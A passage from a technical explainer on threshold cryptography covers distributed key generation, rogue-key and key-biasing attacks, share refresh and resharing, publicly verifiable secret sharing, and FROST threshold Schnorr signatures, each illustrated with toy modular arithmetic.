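Pedersen assumed that most holders are honest, specifically that n is at least 2k − 1. In his protocol, a holder who finds a bad share publishes it with the dealer's signature, which proves where it came from, and then stops. In later versions, the holders exclude a dealer who fails to answer a complaint with a valid share, or who draws k or more complaints, since k − 1 dishonest holders could not make that many. They then continue, leaving that dealer's line out of the sum.

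### Biasing the key by dropping out

Excluding dealers who cheat keeps the protocol running, but it also lets them influence the public key by choosing whether to be excluded. By the time complaints come in, everyone has seen the commitments and can compute the key with and without any particular dealer's contribution.

Suppose holder 3 wants the public key to be an even number. The key is 13 with all three contributions, but without holder 3's it is 4 × 16 = 64, or 18 modulo 23. Holder 3 can choose between them by sending holder 1 a false share at the start and waiting for the complaint. Publishing the correct share in reply would keep the key at 13, so holder 3 publishes another false one, which gets it excluded and makes the key 18.

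In *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) describe an attack of this kind, which they first presented in 1999. It uses two dishonest participants. The first sends false shares to k − 1 honest holders, which leaves it one complaint short of automatic exclusion. The second computes the public key with and without the first participant's contribution, and adds the deciding complaint if the attackers prefer the key without it.

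With keys of realistic size, each candidate ends in a binary 0 with probability one half. The attackers keep the first candidate if it ends in 0 and otherwise switch to the second, so the final key ends in 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Each confederate can stay in or drop out, so ten of them in a large group could choose among 1,024 keys.

The attackers still do not know the private key. But a DKG protocol is supposed to produce every key with equal probability, and security proofs for systems built on Pedersen's protocol had relied on that.

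Gennaro and colleagues repair the protocol by delaying the information that the attackers need. The holders first share their contributions using Pedersen's commitments, which reveal nothing about the numbers inside them. They handle all complaints and fix the list of accepted dealers before anyone can compute any candidate for the public key. Once the list is fixed, each accepted dealer publishes the Feldman values, such as 4, 16 and 2, from which everyone calculates the public key.

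If a dealer refuses to publish those values or publishes false ones, the others reconstruct that dealer's line from the shares they already have. For example, if holder 3 refuses, holders 1 and 2 pool the 9 and 6 they received from holder 3, compute 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, and publish 2^1 = 2 themselves. The public key is 13 whether or not holder 3 cooperates. The reconstruction reveals holder 3's contribution, but the other two remain secret. It requires an extra round of broadcast messages and at least k honest holders.

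Gennaro and colleagues later found that some systems do not need the repair. One is threshold signing with Schnorr signatures, a common type of signature based on discrete logarithms. Suppose an attacker biases the public key and then computes the whole private key, which is 7. The honest holders have enough shares to reconstruct whatever the attacker contributed. Subtracting holder 3's 1 and holder 2's 4 from the 7 leaves 2, which is holder 1's secret. The attacker has in effect computed the discrete logarithm of 4, the only thing holder 1 published about that secret. An attacker who biases the key therefore still has to solve the discrete logarithm problem to compute the private key. Proving that the attacker also cannot forge signatures takes more work, and the resulting guarantee is weaker than with the repaired protocol. A designer can make up for this by using larger numbers, which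 requires more computation, but skipping the repair saves a round of communication.

### Contributions that cancel the others

A more serious attack is possible if holders publish their values without sealing them first. Suppose holder 3 waits until the others have published 4 and 16, whose product is 18 modulo 23. Holder 3 wants the private key to be 9, which has the public key 2^9 = 6 modulo 23, and so divides 6 by 18 modulo 23 to get 8. Publishing 8 cancels out the other contributions. The combined public key becomes 18 × 8 = 144, or 6 modulo 23, so holder 3 knows the whole private key.

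Holder 3 can do this division without knowing any discrete logarithms. In the toy group, anyone can look up that 8 is 2^3, but with a large prime holder 3 would not know the exponent of the published value, which makes it hard to deal shares of it. Holder 3 can pick a share for holder 1, say 4, and choose a slope commitment that fits it, which is 2^4 / 8 = 2. Holder 2 will then test their share against 8 × 2^2 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The share that passes is 5, but holder 3 could find it only by computing a discrete logarithm. Holder 2 therefore gets a bad share and complains.

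If holder 2 is colluding with holder 3, holder 2 won't complain. But together they already have two shares of a 2-of-3 key and could recover it without any trick. Collusion no longer guarantees them enough shares when the threshold is higher. A 3-of-3 key uses parabolas, which give holder 3 another coefficient to adjust, so holder 3 can satisfy both honest holders without help and alone control a key that should require three participants.

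In *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG*, an article for the security company Sigma Prime, Baird works out this attack for thresholds above half the holders. It works against both the simpler protocol and the repaired one, because both assume an honest majority. Baird's construction uses n − k + 2 colluding holders, but n − k + 1 are enough, because an attacker can choose a polynomial of degree k − 1 that satisfies up to k − 1 honest holders. For a 4-of-5 key, two attackers are enough, although signing should take four holders. Pedersen's condition that n be at least 2k − 1 rules this out, because n − k + 1 is then at least k, the number of holders needed to sign.

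According to Baird, the attack first came up in drand, a network that produces public random numbers. Its designers needed a threshold above half to keep the network from splitting into two conflicting versions, so they chose one only slightly above half. Baird recommends that participants publish a hash of their commitments before anyone shows the commitments themselves. The hash is a short fingerprint that fixes the commitments without revealing them, as Pedersen's sealed envelopes did in 1991.

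Another defence is a proof of possession, which shows that a participant knows the secret behind a published value. The participant signs a short message, using their contribution as the private key. Holder 1 can sign with 2, and the others can verify the signature using 4. Holder 3, who obtained 8 by division, cannot sign because they do not know the matching exponent. If each participant must sign their own number in the group, holder 3 also cannot copy holder 1's value and proof, because holder 1 signed "1", not "3".

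Proofs of possession do not stop the last participant from biasing the key. Holder 3 can try different secrets until the combined public key has a pattern they want, then prove knowledge of the secret they chose. Fixing the last twenty bits of the public key takes about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. A protocol that relies on these proofs alone is therefore suitable only for systems that tolerate a biased key.

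### What ChillDKG asks of its participants

Academic descriptions of DKG often assume that participants already have private channels and a reliable broadcast channel. ChillDKG, which Ruffing (2024) presented to Bitcoin developers in *BIP Draft*, includes its own versions of both. It creates keys for FROST, a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures. In January 2026, a proposed Bitcoin standard for FROST signing by the developer siv2r (2026) left key generation to two companion drafts, ChillDKG and one for trusted dealers.

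*ChillDKG*, by Ruffing and Nick, combines Pedersen's protocol with proofs of possession and allows any threshold up to n. Before a session, each participant needs a long-term key pair, called a host key, and authentic copies of everyone else's host public keys. Without authentic copies, an attacker between the participants could impersonate each one to the others. Participants can check the copies by comparing a 32-byte fingerprint of the threshold and the list of keys, for instance in person.

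The participants exchange messages through a coordinator, which they do not have to trust and which may be one of them. Each participant sends the coordinator two messages and receives two back. The first message a participant sends contains their commitments, their proof of possession and an encrypted share for each holder. The sender encrypts each share by adding a pad, a secret number that only the sender and recipient can compute. This lets the coordinator add up the shares without seeing them.

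Holder 3's shares in the example are 5, 8 and 3. If the pads are 6, 9 and 1, the encrypted shares are 0, 6 and 4 modulo 11, and the coordinator forwards their sum, 10. Holder 3 subtracts the pads and gets 10 − 16 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11, the correct combined share. The coordinator also sends the values 4, 16 and 2, the proofs of possession, and the combined slope commitment, 8. After checking the proofs, holder 3 needs to test only the combined share, by comparing 2^5 with 13 × 8^3 modulo 23. Both are 9, so the share passes.

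If this test fails, holder 3 can ask the coordinator for the individual contributions and find out which dealer sent a bad one. This helps with troubleshooting, but it would not convince others, because a dishonest coordinator can make an honest participant look guilty.

A holder whose share passes the test cannot safely use the new key until all the other holders have confirmed that their shares work. Ruffing and Nick give the example of a 2-of-3 Bitcoin wallet in which one participant sends a bad share to the first honest participant and a good share to the second. The first stops, but the second notices nothing and moves money to the new key. The honest participants now have only one usable share, so the money is stuck unless the dishonest one agrees to sign. A company would have the same problem if it set its enforcement gate to accept a key before all the holders had confirmed their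 shares.

In the second message, each participant therefore signs a transcript of the session, which includes the threshold, the combined commitments, the host public keys and the encrypted shares. The coordinator sends the signatures to everyone, and a participant finishes only after collecting valid signatures from all n. A network failure may stop some participants from finishing when others do, but they can finish later once they receive the full set of signatures. A participant who has signed must therefore keep their host secret key even if no reply arrives. Ruffing and Nick advise anyone who plans to use the new key to get confirmation from every participant first.

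The transcript and signatures also serve as a backup file. A participant who loses a device can recover their share from this file and their host secret key. Everyone has the same file, so any participant or the coordinator can supply it. The shares in it are encrypted, so an outside company can store it, though the file shows which public keys belong together. The host secret key needs as much protection as the share itself, because a thief with both the key and the file can compute the share.

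Any single participant, or the coordinator, can make the whole session fail. Ruffing and Nick accept this because a group rarely creates a key and can investigate before trying again. If the protocol instead excluded unresponsive participants, the group would start with fewer holders, and a dishonest coordinator could exclude people at will. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol that is guaranteed to produce a key in three rounds if a majority of participants are honest.

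Ruffing and Nick warn against using ChillDKG with anything other than FROST unless someone has analysed the combination, since ChillDKG inherits the weaknesses of Pedersen's protocol. In Bitcoin, for example, a participant could exploit influence over a public key. A Taproot public key can contain a hidden second set of conditions for spending the money. With the standard version of the protocol, a malicious participant could secretly build in a condition that lets them spend alone, without ever learning the private key. ChillDKG prevents this by having all participants adjust the finished key in the same way, so that it has no usable hidden condition.

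### When a dealer is good enough

A DKG protocol produces a new random key, so it cannot split a key that already exists. If the private key 7 is already in use, its owner has to act as dealer. The other holders can check their shares against the public key 13, but they have to trust that no copy of the original key still exists.

Replacing the key is therefore better where possible. A company that controls its own enforcement gate can create a new key with a DKG protocol, configure the gate to accept it and retire the old one. Importing the old key makes more sense when the matching public key is built into devices or contracts that the owner cannot update.

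A dealer is also reasonable when one person owns all the shares and splits the key only to guard against loss or theft. That person is entitled to sign alone anyway, so there is nobody to cheat. The remaining risk is that malicious software on the computer that splits the key could copy it. Using an offline machine and wiping it afterwards reduces this risk. With a DKG protocol, no machine ever has the whole key, but the owner has to get several devices to communicate. An administrator who controls k of those devices can collect enough shares to compute the key, which removes the benefit.

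When all n holders must sign, Ruffing and Nick suggest a simpler method called MuSig2. Each holder creates an ordinary key pair, and anyone can combine the public keys into one without running a DKG protocol.

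## Refreshing shares and replacing their holders

An authorization key may stay in use for years, while staff leave, companies replace servers, and intruders get into one machine after another. A 2-of-3 key protects against the theft of one share, but the thief can steal a second at any time while the key is in use. Someone who copies holder 1's share in January and holder 2's in November has the key, even if holder 1 found and removed the intruder in February.

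Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied this mobile attacker in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. They modeled it on a computer virus that can infect only a limited fraction of a network's machines at any moment, but leaves some as it enters others and may eventually visit them all. Earlier work had assumed a limit on the number of machines an attacker could reach over the whole life of the system. Ostrovsky and Yung assumed instead that infected machines restart in a clean state about as fast as the virus spreads, since otherwise the attacker would soon control every machine.

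Changing the key regularly would defeat such an attacker, but every enforcement gate that stores the public key would need an update each time. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) described a practical way to keep the key and replace only the shares, called share refresh. The holders replace all the shares at the start of each period, such as a week. If a secret has to last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time a thief has to collect k shares from five years to one week.

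### Adding a line that starts at zero

As in key generation, the holders can add lines by adding their shares. If the added line has the value 0 at position 0, the sum hides the same secret but changes every holder's share. For example, adding 4x to the line 7 + 3x gives 7 + 7x, and the secret is still 7.

| Holder | Old share | Value of 4x modulo 11 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
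| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Holders 1 and 2 now compute 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is still 7 modulo 11. A thief with holder 1's old share, 10, and holder 2's new share, also 10, gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, the wrong key. The thief can't narrow down the secret either, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one old slope and one new slope would have produced the two stolen shares.

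The holders create the added line together, the same way they would create a new key. Suppose holder 1 picks 2x, holder 2 picks 3x and holder 3 picks 10x, which add up to 15x, or 4x modulo 11. Holder 1 receives the values of the other two lines at x = 1, which are 3 and 10, adds 2 from its own line, and gets 15, or 4 modulo 11.

A dishonest holder could ruin the key by dealing from a line that does not start at zero. If holder 3 used 1 + 10x, the secret would change from 7 to 8 and the gate would reject every later signature. Feldman's commitments prevent this. Holder 3 publishes a commitment to the slope, 2^10 = 12, and nothing for the constant term, which the others take to be 0. Holder 2 should receive 9 and checks that 2^9 and 12^2 are equal modulo 23, which they are, since both are 6. The false line would have given holder 2 the number 10, and the check would fail because 2^10 is 12,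 not 6.

If holder 2 complains, holder 3 has to reveal the number it sent and the randomness it used to encrypt that number. Everyone can then repeat the encryption and compare the result with holder 3's broadcast message to tell which of the two is lying. If holder 3 cheated, the others leave out its line. This does not change the key, because every valid line adds zero to the secret. In key generation, however, this kind of exclusion let attackers influence the public key.

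These protocols are easy to get wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later found attacks on existing schemes for verifiably refreshing shares and proposed changes to resist them.

### Keeping the periods apart

The protection holds as long as the attacker gets fewer than k shares in any one period. Herzberg and colleagues also require that fewer than half the holders be compromised in a period, so that enough honest ones remain to carry out the refresh. A holder whose machine is compromised during the refresh counts as compromised in both the old period and the new one.

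With the toy key, for example, holder 3's share changed by 1. Dividing 1 by 3 modulo 11 gives 4, so holder 3 can work out that the added line was 4x. An intruder who has holder 1's old share and is on holder 3's machine at that moment could use this line to compute holder 1's new share, but doesn't need to, because the two holders' old shares already give the key.

Intruders can also record the encrypted messages of a refresh and steal a decryption key later. If they have holder 1's old share and decryption key, they can read the changes sent to holder 1 and compute the new share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have the holders replace their encryption and signing keys in every period. Each holder announces the new public key in a message signed with the old private key. An intruder who has the old private key can announce a false public key, but the real holder will still announce the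 genuine one. The two conflicting announcements prove that someone stole the old private key.

Refreshing is also hard to schedule when the holders are people approving requests from their phones. Chen and Lindell's basic refresh protocol requires each participant to connect twice. Another version of their protocol requires only one connection, provided that some machines are always online and at least one of those is honest. Holders should not erase their old shares until everyone has confirmed the new ones. In a 2-of-2 split, if one holder switches to the new share and erases the old one while the other aborts, they are left with one new share and one old share, which together do not reconstruct the key.

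Each refresh takes more communication in a larger group, because every holder sends an encrypted number to every other holder. With 64 holders, that is 4,032 numbers. Falk, Noble and Rabin, in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, reduced each holder's communication to an amount that does not grow with the group. Some of their protocols give up a guarantee to achieve this. One, for example, keeps the secret private but does not stop an attacker from destroying it.

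### Repairing a lost share

A holder whose machine crashes during a refresh is left with a useless share, and an intruder may also alter a share without anyone noticing. To find such shares, each holder keeps a list of the public values that correspond to all the current shares. After the refresh above, the values are 2^3 = 8, 2^10 = 12 and 2^6 = 18. The holders compare lists before each new refresh, and if a holder's entry for its own share differs from the majority's entry for it, that share needs repair.

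Suppose holder 3 has lost the share 6. Holders 1 and 2 jointly create a random line that is zero at position 3, such as 5 + 2x modulo 11, and add its values to their shares before sending them, because holder 3 could compute the key from the original shares. Holder 1 sends 3 + 7 = 10, and holder 2 sends 10 + 9 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. The line through these two points falls by 2 at each step, so its value at position 3 is 6, the missing share. Its value at position 0 is 12, or 1 modulo 11, from which holder 3 learns nothing about the key.

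Chen and Lindell use a related method to add a holder without changing the threshold. The other holders remove someone by refreshing their shares and sending that person nothing.

### Handing the key to a new group

When a new department takes over the approvals or the company wants a different threshold, refreshing the shares is not enough. Resharing moves the key to another set of holders without anyone reassembling it. Each of k old holders treats their share as a secret and splits it among the new holders. Each new holder then combines the pieces they received into a new share, using the same weights that would have recovered the key from the old shares.

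Suppose old holders 1 and 2 transfer control of the key to Ana, Ben and Cleo, who take positions 1, 2 and 3 in a new 2-of-3 group. Old holder 1 has weight 2 and old holder 2 has weight −1, so each new holder doubles the piece from old holder 1 and subtracts the piece from old holder 2.

| Source | Line | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old holder 1, share 3 | 3 + 5x | 8 | 2 | 7 | 8 and 9 |
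| Old holder 2, share 10 | 10 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 0 | 12 and 16 |
| New shares | 7 + 6x | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 and 18 |

Ana and Ben together can compute 2 × 2 − 8 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. For a new threshold of 3, the old holders would have used parabolas instead of lines.

An earlier protocol of this kind relied on the old holders to be honest. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) showed that the new holders need two checks. One check uses Feldman's commitments to establish that the pieces from each old holder are consistent with one another.

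But old holder 2 could pass this check and still sabotage the handover by splitting the wrong number. Suppose holder 2 splits 9 instead of 10, using the line 9 + 4x. The pieces are 2, 6 and 10, and all of them match the commitments, 6 and 16. The new group would then hold consistent shares of the key 2 × 3 − 9 = −3, or 8, which the gate does not accept. If the old holders had already erased their shares, the real key would be lost.

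In the second check, the new holders verify that the old holders split the right shares. They raise the first commitment from each old holder to that holder's weight, multiply the results, and compare the product with the public key. In the honest case, the product is 8^2 / 12 = 13 modulo 23, which matches the public key. With the false share, it is 8^2 / 6 = 3 modulo 23, so the check fails.

This reveals that someone cheated but not who, so Wong and Wing have the group start again with a different set of k old holders. Wong and Wing also assume that all the new holders are honest, since a single false rejection aborts the run. They require k to be more than half of the old group, because the new holders learn the public key from the old ones and k colluding holders could all announce the same false value. With an authorization key, the new holders can get the public key from the gate instead.

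*Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the cheat by checking each old holder's first commitment against the public value of that holder's share. Old holder 2's public value is 12, so a first commitment of 6 shows that holder 2 cheated, and the others exclude holder 2 and restart. The new holders can prepare for the next handover by combining the commitments with the same weights, as in the last row of the table. Anyone can compute Ana's public value as 13 × 18, or 4 modulo 23, which matches her share of 2.

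### Former holders still have power

After the handover, old holders 1 and 2 can still combine 3 and 10 to get 7. The gate still accepts the same public key, so it cannot distinguish their signature from one made by Ana and Ben. Refreshing and resharing both depend on holders erasing their old shares. Ostrovsky and Yung noted that protection against a mobile attacker is impossible if machines cannot erase parts of their memory.

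A holder cannot prove cryptographically that they have erased an old share, because a holder who kept a copy could send exactly the same messages. A holder may also keep a copy by accident, since a nightly server backup will preserve old shares unless someone has excluded them.

A group can recover the key only if k of its members kept shares from the same period. Suppose holder 1 leaves with the original share, 10, and holder 2 leaves after the refresh with the new share, also 10. Combining these shares gives the wrong key. But if holder 2 also kept the earlier share, 2, they can recover the key, 7, and sign whatever they like. A former holder can do the same with a dishonest colleague who still works at the company.

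The only way to end the power of k former holders whose shares come from the same period is to create a new key and make the gate reject the old one. For a 2-of-3 key, a replacement is worth considering once two people who held shares in the same period have left. Refreshing shares is much more useful against intruders, who must steal k shares from the same period, than against insiders, who can keep their old shares.

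### Letting outsiders check the shares

In the schemes described so far, each holder receives a share privately, and only that holder can check it. An auditor who wants to know whether Ana, Ben and Cleo received good shares has to trust what they report. Publicly verifiable secret sharing removes the need for that trust. *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified*, by Das, Xiang and colleagues, defines it as a protocol whose transcript lets any third party verify that the dealer ensured each holder receives their share.

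One way to do this is to publish every share in encrypted form, with a proof that the encrypted numbers match the commitments. Breidenbach and colleagues use a proof based on random masks, much like the coin-tossing test by Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård. Suppose old holder 1 must prove that the pieces of 3 + 5x are good. Holder 1 creates many random lines as masks, commits to each, and encrypts the lines' values for the new holders. A hash of all this then determines which masks holder 1 must open and which stay sealed.

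For an opened mask, holder 1 reveals the random seed that generated it, so anyone can rebuild the mask and its encryptions and compare them with the originals. For a sealed mask, holder 1 publishes the sum of the mask and the secret line. If the mask is 2 + 8x, the sum is 5 + 2x modulo 11. At position 3, the sum is 11, which is 0 modulo 11. Cleo decrypts her value of the mask, 4, and subtracts it from 0 to get −4, or 7 modulo 11, which is her piece. An outsider cannot decrypt the 4 but can check that the sum matches the commitments. For the constant terms, 2^5 must equal 4 × 8 modulo 23, and both are 9.

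Cleo needs only one good sealed mask. To cheat her, holder 1 would have to corrupt every mask that stays sealed and none of the masks it has to open, which means guessing the whole selection. With 40 masks, 20 of them sealed, the chance of guessing correctly is about one in 138 billion. But the selection comes from a hash, so a dishonest dealer can keep trying new sets of masks in private until the selection matches the guess. Real systems need enough masks to make this search infeasible.

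This suits an audit because, even months after the protocol ends, an auditor who holds no share can check that every listed holder was sent a valid share and that the shares belong to the key the gate accepts. Everyone can also see whether a disputed share is valid, which avoids arguments over complaints. The auditor still cannot verify that the old holders erased anything, or that Ana, Ben and Cleo are three independent people rather than three accounts run by one administrator.

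Das and colleagues avoid most of the encryption proofs by having the dealer send the shares privately and collect signed acknowledgments from the holders who received good ones. The dealer then publishes the signatures, along with the shares of any holders who did not reply. On a network with a known maximum delay, honest holders always reply to an honest dealer in time, so an honest dealer reveals only dishonest holders' shares.

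### Resharing on the Internet Computer

*Non-interactive distributed key generation and key resharing* (Groth, 2021) describes publicly verifiable protocols that run on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform whose machines jointly sign with shared keys. One protocol creates a key. Another gives fresh shares of an existing key to the same machines, different ones, or a mixture, so it can be used for both refresh and resharing. The public key stays the same.

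Publishing encrypted shares creates a risk because a thief can save the ciphertexts and steal the decryption keys later. Groth's encryption scheme has forward secrecy, so a machine can update its decryption key to one that no longer opens old messages, though it must erase the old key. The machine's public key stays the same, so it does not have to announce a new one in every period, as it would in the scheme by Herzberg and colleagues.

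The scheme has to cut each share into small chunks before encrypting it, because decryption yields the generator raised to the chunk, and the receiver has to search for the exponent. Searching all 256-bit numbers is infeasible, but if the share is cut into sixteen 16-bit chunks, each chunk has only 65,536 possible values. Chunking makes the ciphertexts longer. Groth offsets some of this increase by encrypting for all the receivers at once, which makes the ciphertext up to five times smaller than separate ones.

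The dealer also has to prove that the chunks are small enough for the receiver to find by searching. Groth uses an approximate proof, which increases the time needed to decrypt a share, according to the notes *Groth21 PVSS*. With an approximate proof, a dishonest dealer can use chunks somewhat larger than the rules allow, so the receiver must be ready to search a wider range.

Some blockchain designs would pass a key through a long sequence of committees in this way. *Practical Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing with Thousands of Parties* (Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, 2021) presents a scheme for committees of that size, where efficiency matters far more than it does for a company with three or five holders.

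### When messages may be late

Herzberg and colleagues assumed that all holders share a clock and that broadcast messages arrive instantly. On a real network, a message may take a second or a day. If no limit on the delay is known, the holders cannot tell a slow dealer from one who is deliberately sending nothing, so a protocol that waits for everybody may wait forever. An attacker who can delay messages could also prevent a holder from refreshing, which would keep an old share in use well beyond its planned week.

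VSS protocols for such asynchronous networks can tolerate just under a third of the participants being dishonest, rather than just under half. With four holders, the protocol has to continue after hearing from three, because the fourth may never answer. But the fourth may be honest and slow, while one of the three who answered is lying. With only three holders in total, the protocol cannot tolerate even one dishonest holder.

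Complaints also require holders with good shares to stay available to help anyone who complains about a bad one, and a dishonest holder can keep the others waiting by neither complaining nor confirming. The protocol by Das and colleagues avoids this, and guarantees that once any honest holder finishes, all the other honest holders will too. They tested it with up to 256 machines around the world. It finished 5 to 11 times faster than an earlier scheme with similar guarantees and used about an eighth of the bandwidth.

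Breidenbach and colleagues rely on a separate consensus system to ensure that all dealers see the same messages in the same order. They designed the protocol for Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, and aimed for groups of 16 to 64 members that run it at most once every 15 minutes. A weekly refresh is far less demanding. The recipients do not have to send anything, so one of them can be a backup device with no network connection.

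If the dealers run the consensus system themselves, fewer than a third of them can be dishonest. If they use an existing blockchain, that limit applies to the blockchain's operators instead, so three holders of a 2-of-3 key could complete a refresh even if one of them is dishonest, however slowly messages arrive.

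## Signing without putting the key back together

The holders can now create a key together, check their shares and replace them, but they still need a safe way to use the key. If holders 1 and 2 of a 2-of-3 key approve an invoice by pooling their shares, 10 and 2, some machine has to compute the private key, 7. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy of the key and sign alone from then on. Refreshing the shares afterwards does not help, because it leaves the key unchanged.

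Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel published a way around this in 1989, in *Threshold Cryptosystems*. Their paper dealt with encrypted messages, where the idea is easiest to see. Suppose a sender encrypts a message to the public key 13. The sender picks a random exponent, 3, publishes 2^3 = 8, and hides the message by multiplying it by 13^3, which is 12 modulo 23. The owner of the private key, 7, can compute the same 12 as 8^7 and divide it out.

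Holders 1 and 2 can compute 8^7 without knowing the key, 7. Each multiplies their share by the weight they would have used to recover the key. Holder 1 gets 2 × 10 = 20 and holder 2 gets −1 × 2 = −2, both of which equal 9 modulo 11. Each then raises 8 to the power 9, which gives 9 modulo 23, and anyone can multiply the two results to get 81, which is 12 modulo 23. Multiplying the results adds the weighted shares in the exponent, where they sum to the key, and recovering the key from there would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.

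Signatures took longer, because the common kinds also need a new secret number for each signature. Starting in 1996, Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin published protocols for the US government's DSA signatures, and Stinson and Strobl published one for Schnorr signatures in 2001.

### A signature by holders 1 and 2

To make a Schnorr signature alone, the key's owner picks a random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = g^r. The owner then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes

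z = r + c × private key.

The signature is the pair R and z. A verifier recomputes c and checks that g^z equals R × (public key)^c.

Both r and the key enter the formula for z by addition, so two holders can each compute a part of z and add the parts. Suppose holder 1 picks the nonce 5, holder 2 picks 9, and we use 4 in place of the hash.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 5 | 9 | (nobody computes this) |
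| 2^nonce modulo 23 | 9 | 6 | R = 9 × 6 = 54, or 8 |
| Weight × share modulo 11 | 9 | 9 | (nobody computes this) |
| Nonce + 4 × weighted share, modulo 11 | 8 | 1 | z = 9 |

The enforcement gate receives R = 8 and z = 9. It computes 2^9 = 6 and 8 × 13^4 = 6, both modulo 23, and accepts. The gate runs the same code as for a single signer, and R and z don't reveal which two holders took part.

If holder 2 sends a wrong partial result, the final check fails, and the commitments from verifiable secret sharing (VSS) let anyone identify the faulty holder. Anyone can compute the public value of holder 1's share, 12, from the commitments 13 and 8. Holder 1's partial result of 8 is valid because 2^8 and 9 × 12^(2 × 4) both equal 3 modulo 23. Holder 2's correct result passes a similar test.

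The nonce hides the share only if it is used once. If holder 1 reuses the nonce 5 for a second signature, whose challenge is 6, the second partial result is 5 + 6 × 9 = 59, or 4 modulo 11. Subtracting one partial result from the other cancels the nonce and gives −2 × the weighted share = 4 modulo 11. The weighted share is then 9, and dividing it by holder 1's weight modulo 11 gives the share, 10.

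### Five signatures for the price of four

The protocol above is unsafe when the holders run several signing sessions at once, as a busy payment system would. A dishonest holder 1 can wait for holder 2's public nonce value before choosing its own nonce. The challenge is a hash that depends on both nonces, so holder 1 can try different nonces and choose among the resulting challenges. This is harmless in a single session.

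With four sessions open in the toy group, holder 1 can forge a signature on a fifth message. Say holder 2 has agreed to sign four ordinary invoices and published the nonce values 6, 2, 16 and 4. In each session, holder 1 finds one nonce that gives challenge 0 and another that gives challenge 1, but doesn't commit to either yet.

Holder 1 first builds an R for the forged invoice out of holder 2's four values, raising them to the powers 1, 2, 4 and 8:

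6^1 × 2^2 × 16^4 × 4^8 = 12 modulo 23.

Hashing this R with the forged invoice gives a challenge, say 5. Since 5 = 1 + 4, holder 1 completes the first and third sessions with challenge 1 and the other two with challenge 0.

| Session | Holder 2's nonce | Public nonce value | Multiplier | Challenge | Holder 2's partial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
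| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Holder 1 multiplies the partial results by the multipliers and adds them up, which gives 7 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 33, or 0 modulo 11. Holder 1's own contribution is 5 × 9 = 45, or 1 modulo 11. The forged signature on the invoice, which Holder 2 has never seen, is R = 12 and z = 1. The gate accepts it because 2^1 and 12 × 13^5 are both 2 modulo 23.

The multipliers 1, 2, 4 and 8 can make any total from 0 to 15, which covers every possible challenge modulo 11. For a real key the challenges won't be 0 and 1, but any two different challenges work if holder 1 divides the multiplier by their difference. The number of sessions needed equals the number of binary digits in q, which is about 256 for commonly used keys.

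Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues discovered this method in *On the (in)security of ROS*. They ran it on blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme, and forged one in a few seconds using 256 simultaneous sessions. With 128 sessions, the forgery takes roughly 2^32 steps, which is still a small computation. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions needed for a forgery within seconds to 192.

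The attack also works against the threshold Schnorr scheme of Gennaro and colleagues and the first version of FROST, from January 2020. The proof by Gennaro and colleagues covers only one session at a time, so the attack does not contradict it. But the attack does limit their finding that threshold Schnorr signatures can do without the repaired version of distributed key generation (DKG). The holders in their scheme also use a DKG protocol to create each nonce, and Benhamouda and colleagues point out that the attack fails if they use the repaired version for this. The holders could also sign one message at a time, which creates a queue, or seal their nonce values before revealing them, as Pedersen's holders did with their contributions to a key. Sealing the values and using the repaired DKG each add a round of messages.

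### How FROST binds the nonces

In July 2020, FROST's designers, Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg, published their remedy, which needs no extra round. Each holder now picks two nonces and publishes a public value for each. Each holder also gets a binding factor, a number computed by hashing the message, the list of signers and everyone's public values. The holder multiplies the second nonce by this factor, adds the first, and signs with the result.

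| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nonces | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Published values | 8 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Binding factor (stand-in for the hash) | 2 | 4 |
| Nonce used for signing | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 |
| Its public value modulo 23 | 8 × 2^2 = 9 | 2 × 4^4 = 6 |

The nonces are again 5 and 9, so the rest of the calculation is unchanged and the signature is still 8 and 9.

Holder 1 can no longer prepare two challenges for the same nonce value of holder 2. To change the challenge, holder 1 has to change the message or a nonce value, and either change gives holder 2 a new binding factor. If the binding factor becomes 7 instead of 4, holder 2 signs with 1 + 7 × 2 = 15, or 4 modulo 11, and the public value becomes 16 instead of 6. The forger has to fix R before learning the challenge, but the values that go into R now depend on choices the forger can make only after learning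 it.

The security proof for FROST relies on a somewhat stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms. The assumption is that an attacker who is given k group elements, and can obtain the discrete logarithms of any k − 1 elements, still cannot find the logarithms of all k given elements.

Since the nonces do not depend on the message being signed, holders can publish a batch of values in advance. Each holder then sends only one message when a request arrives. However, every holder must keep track of which nonces they have used. A server restored from last night's backup may reuse a nonce and so reveal its share.

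### What RFC 9591 settles

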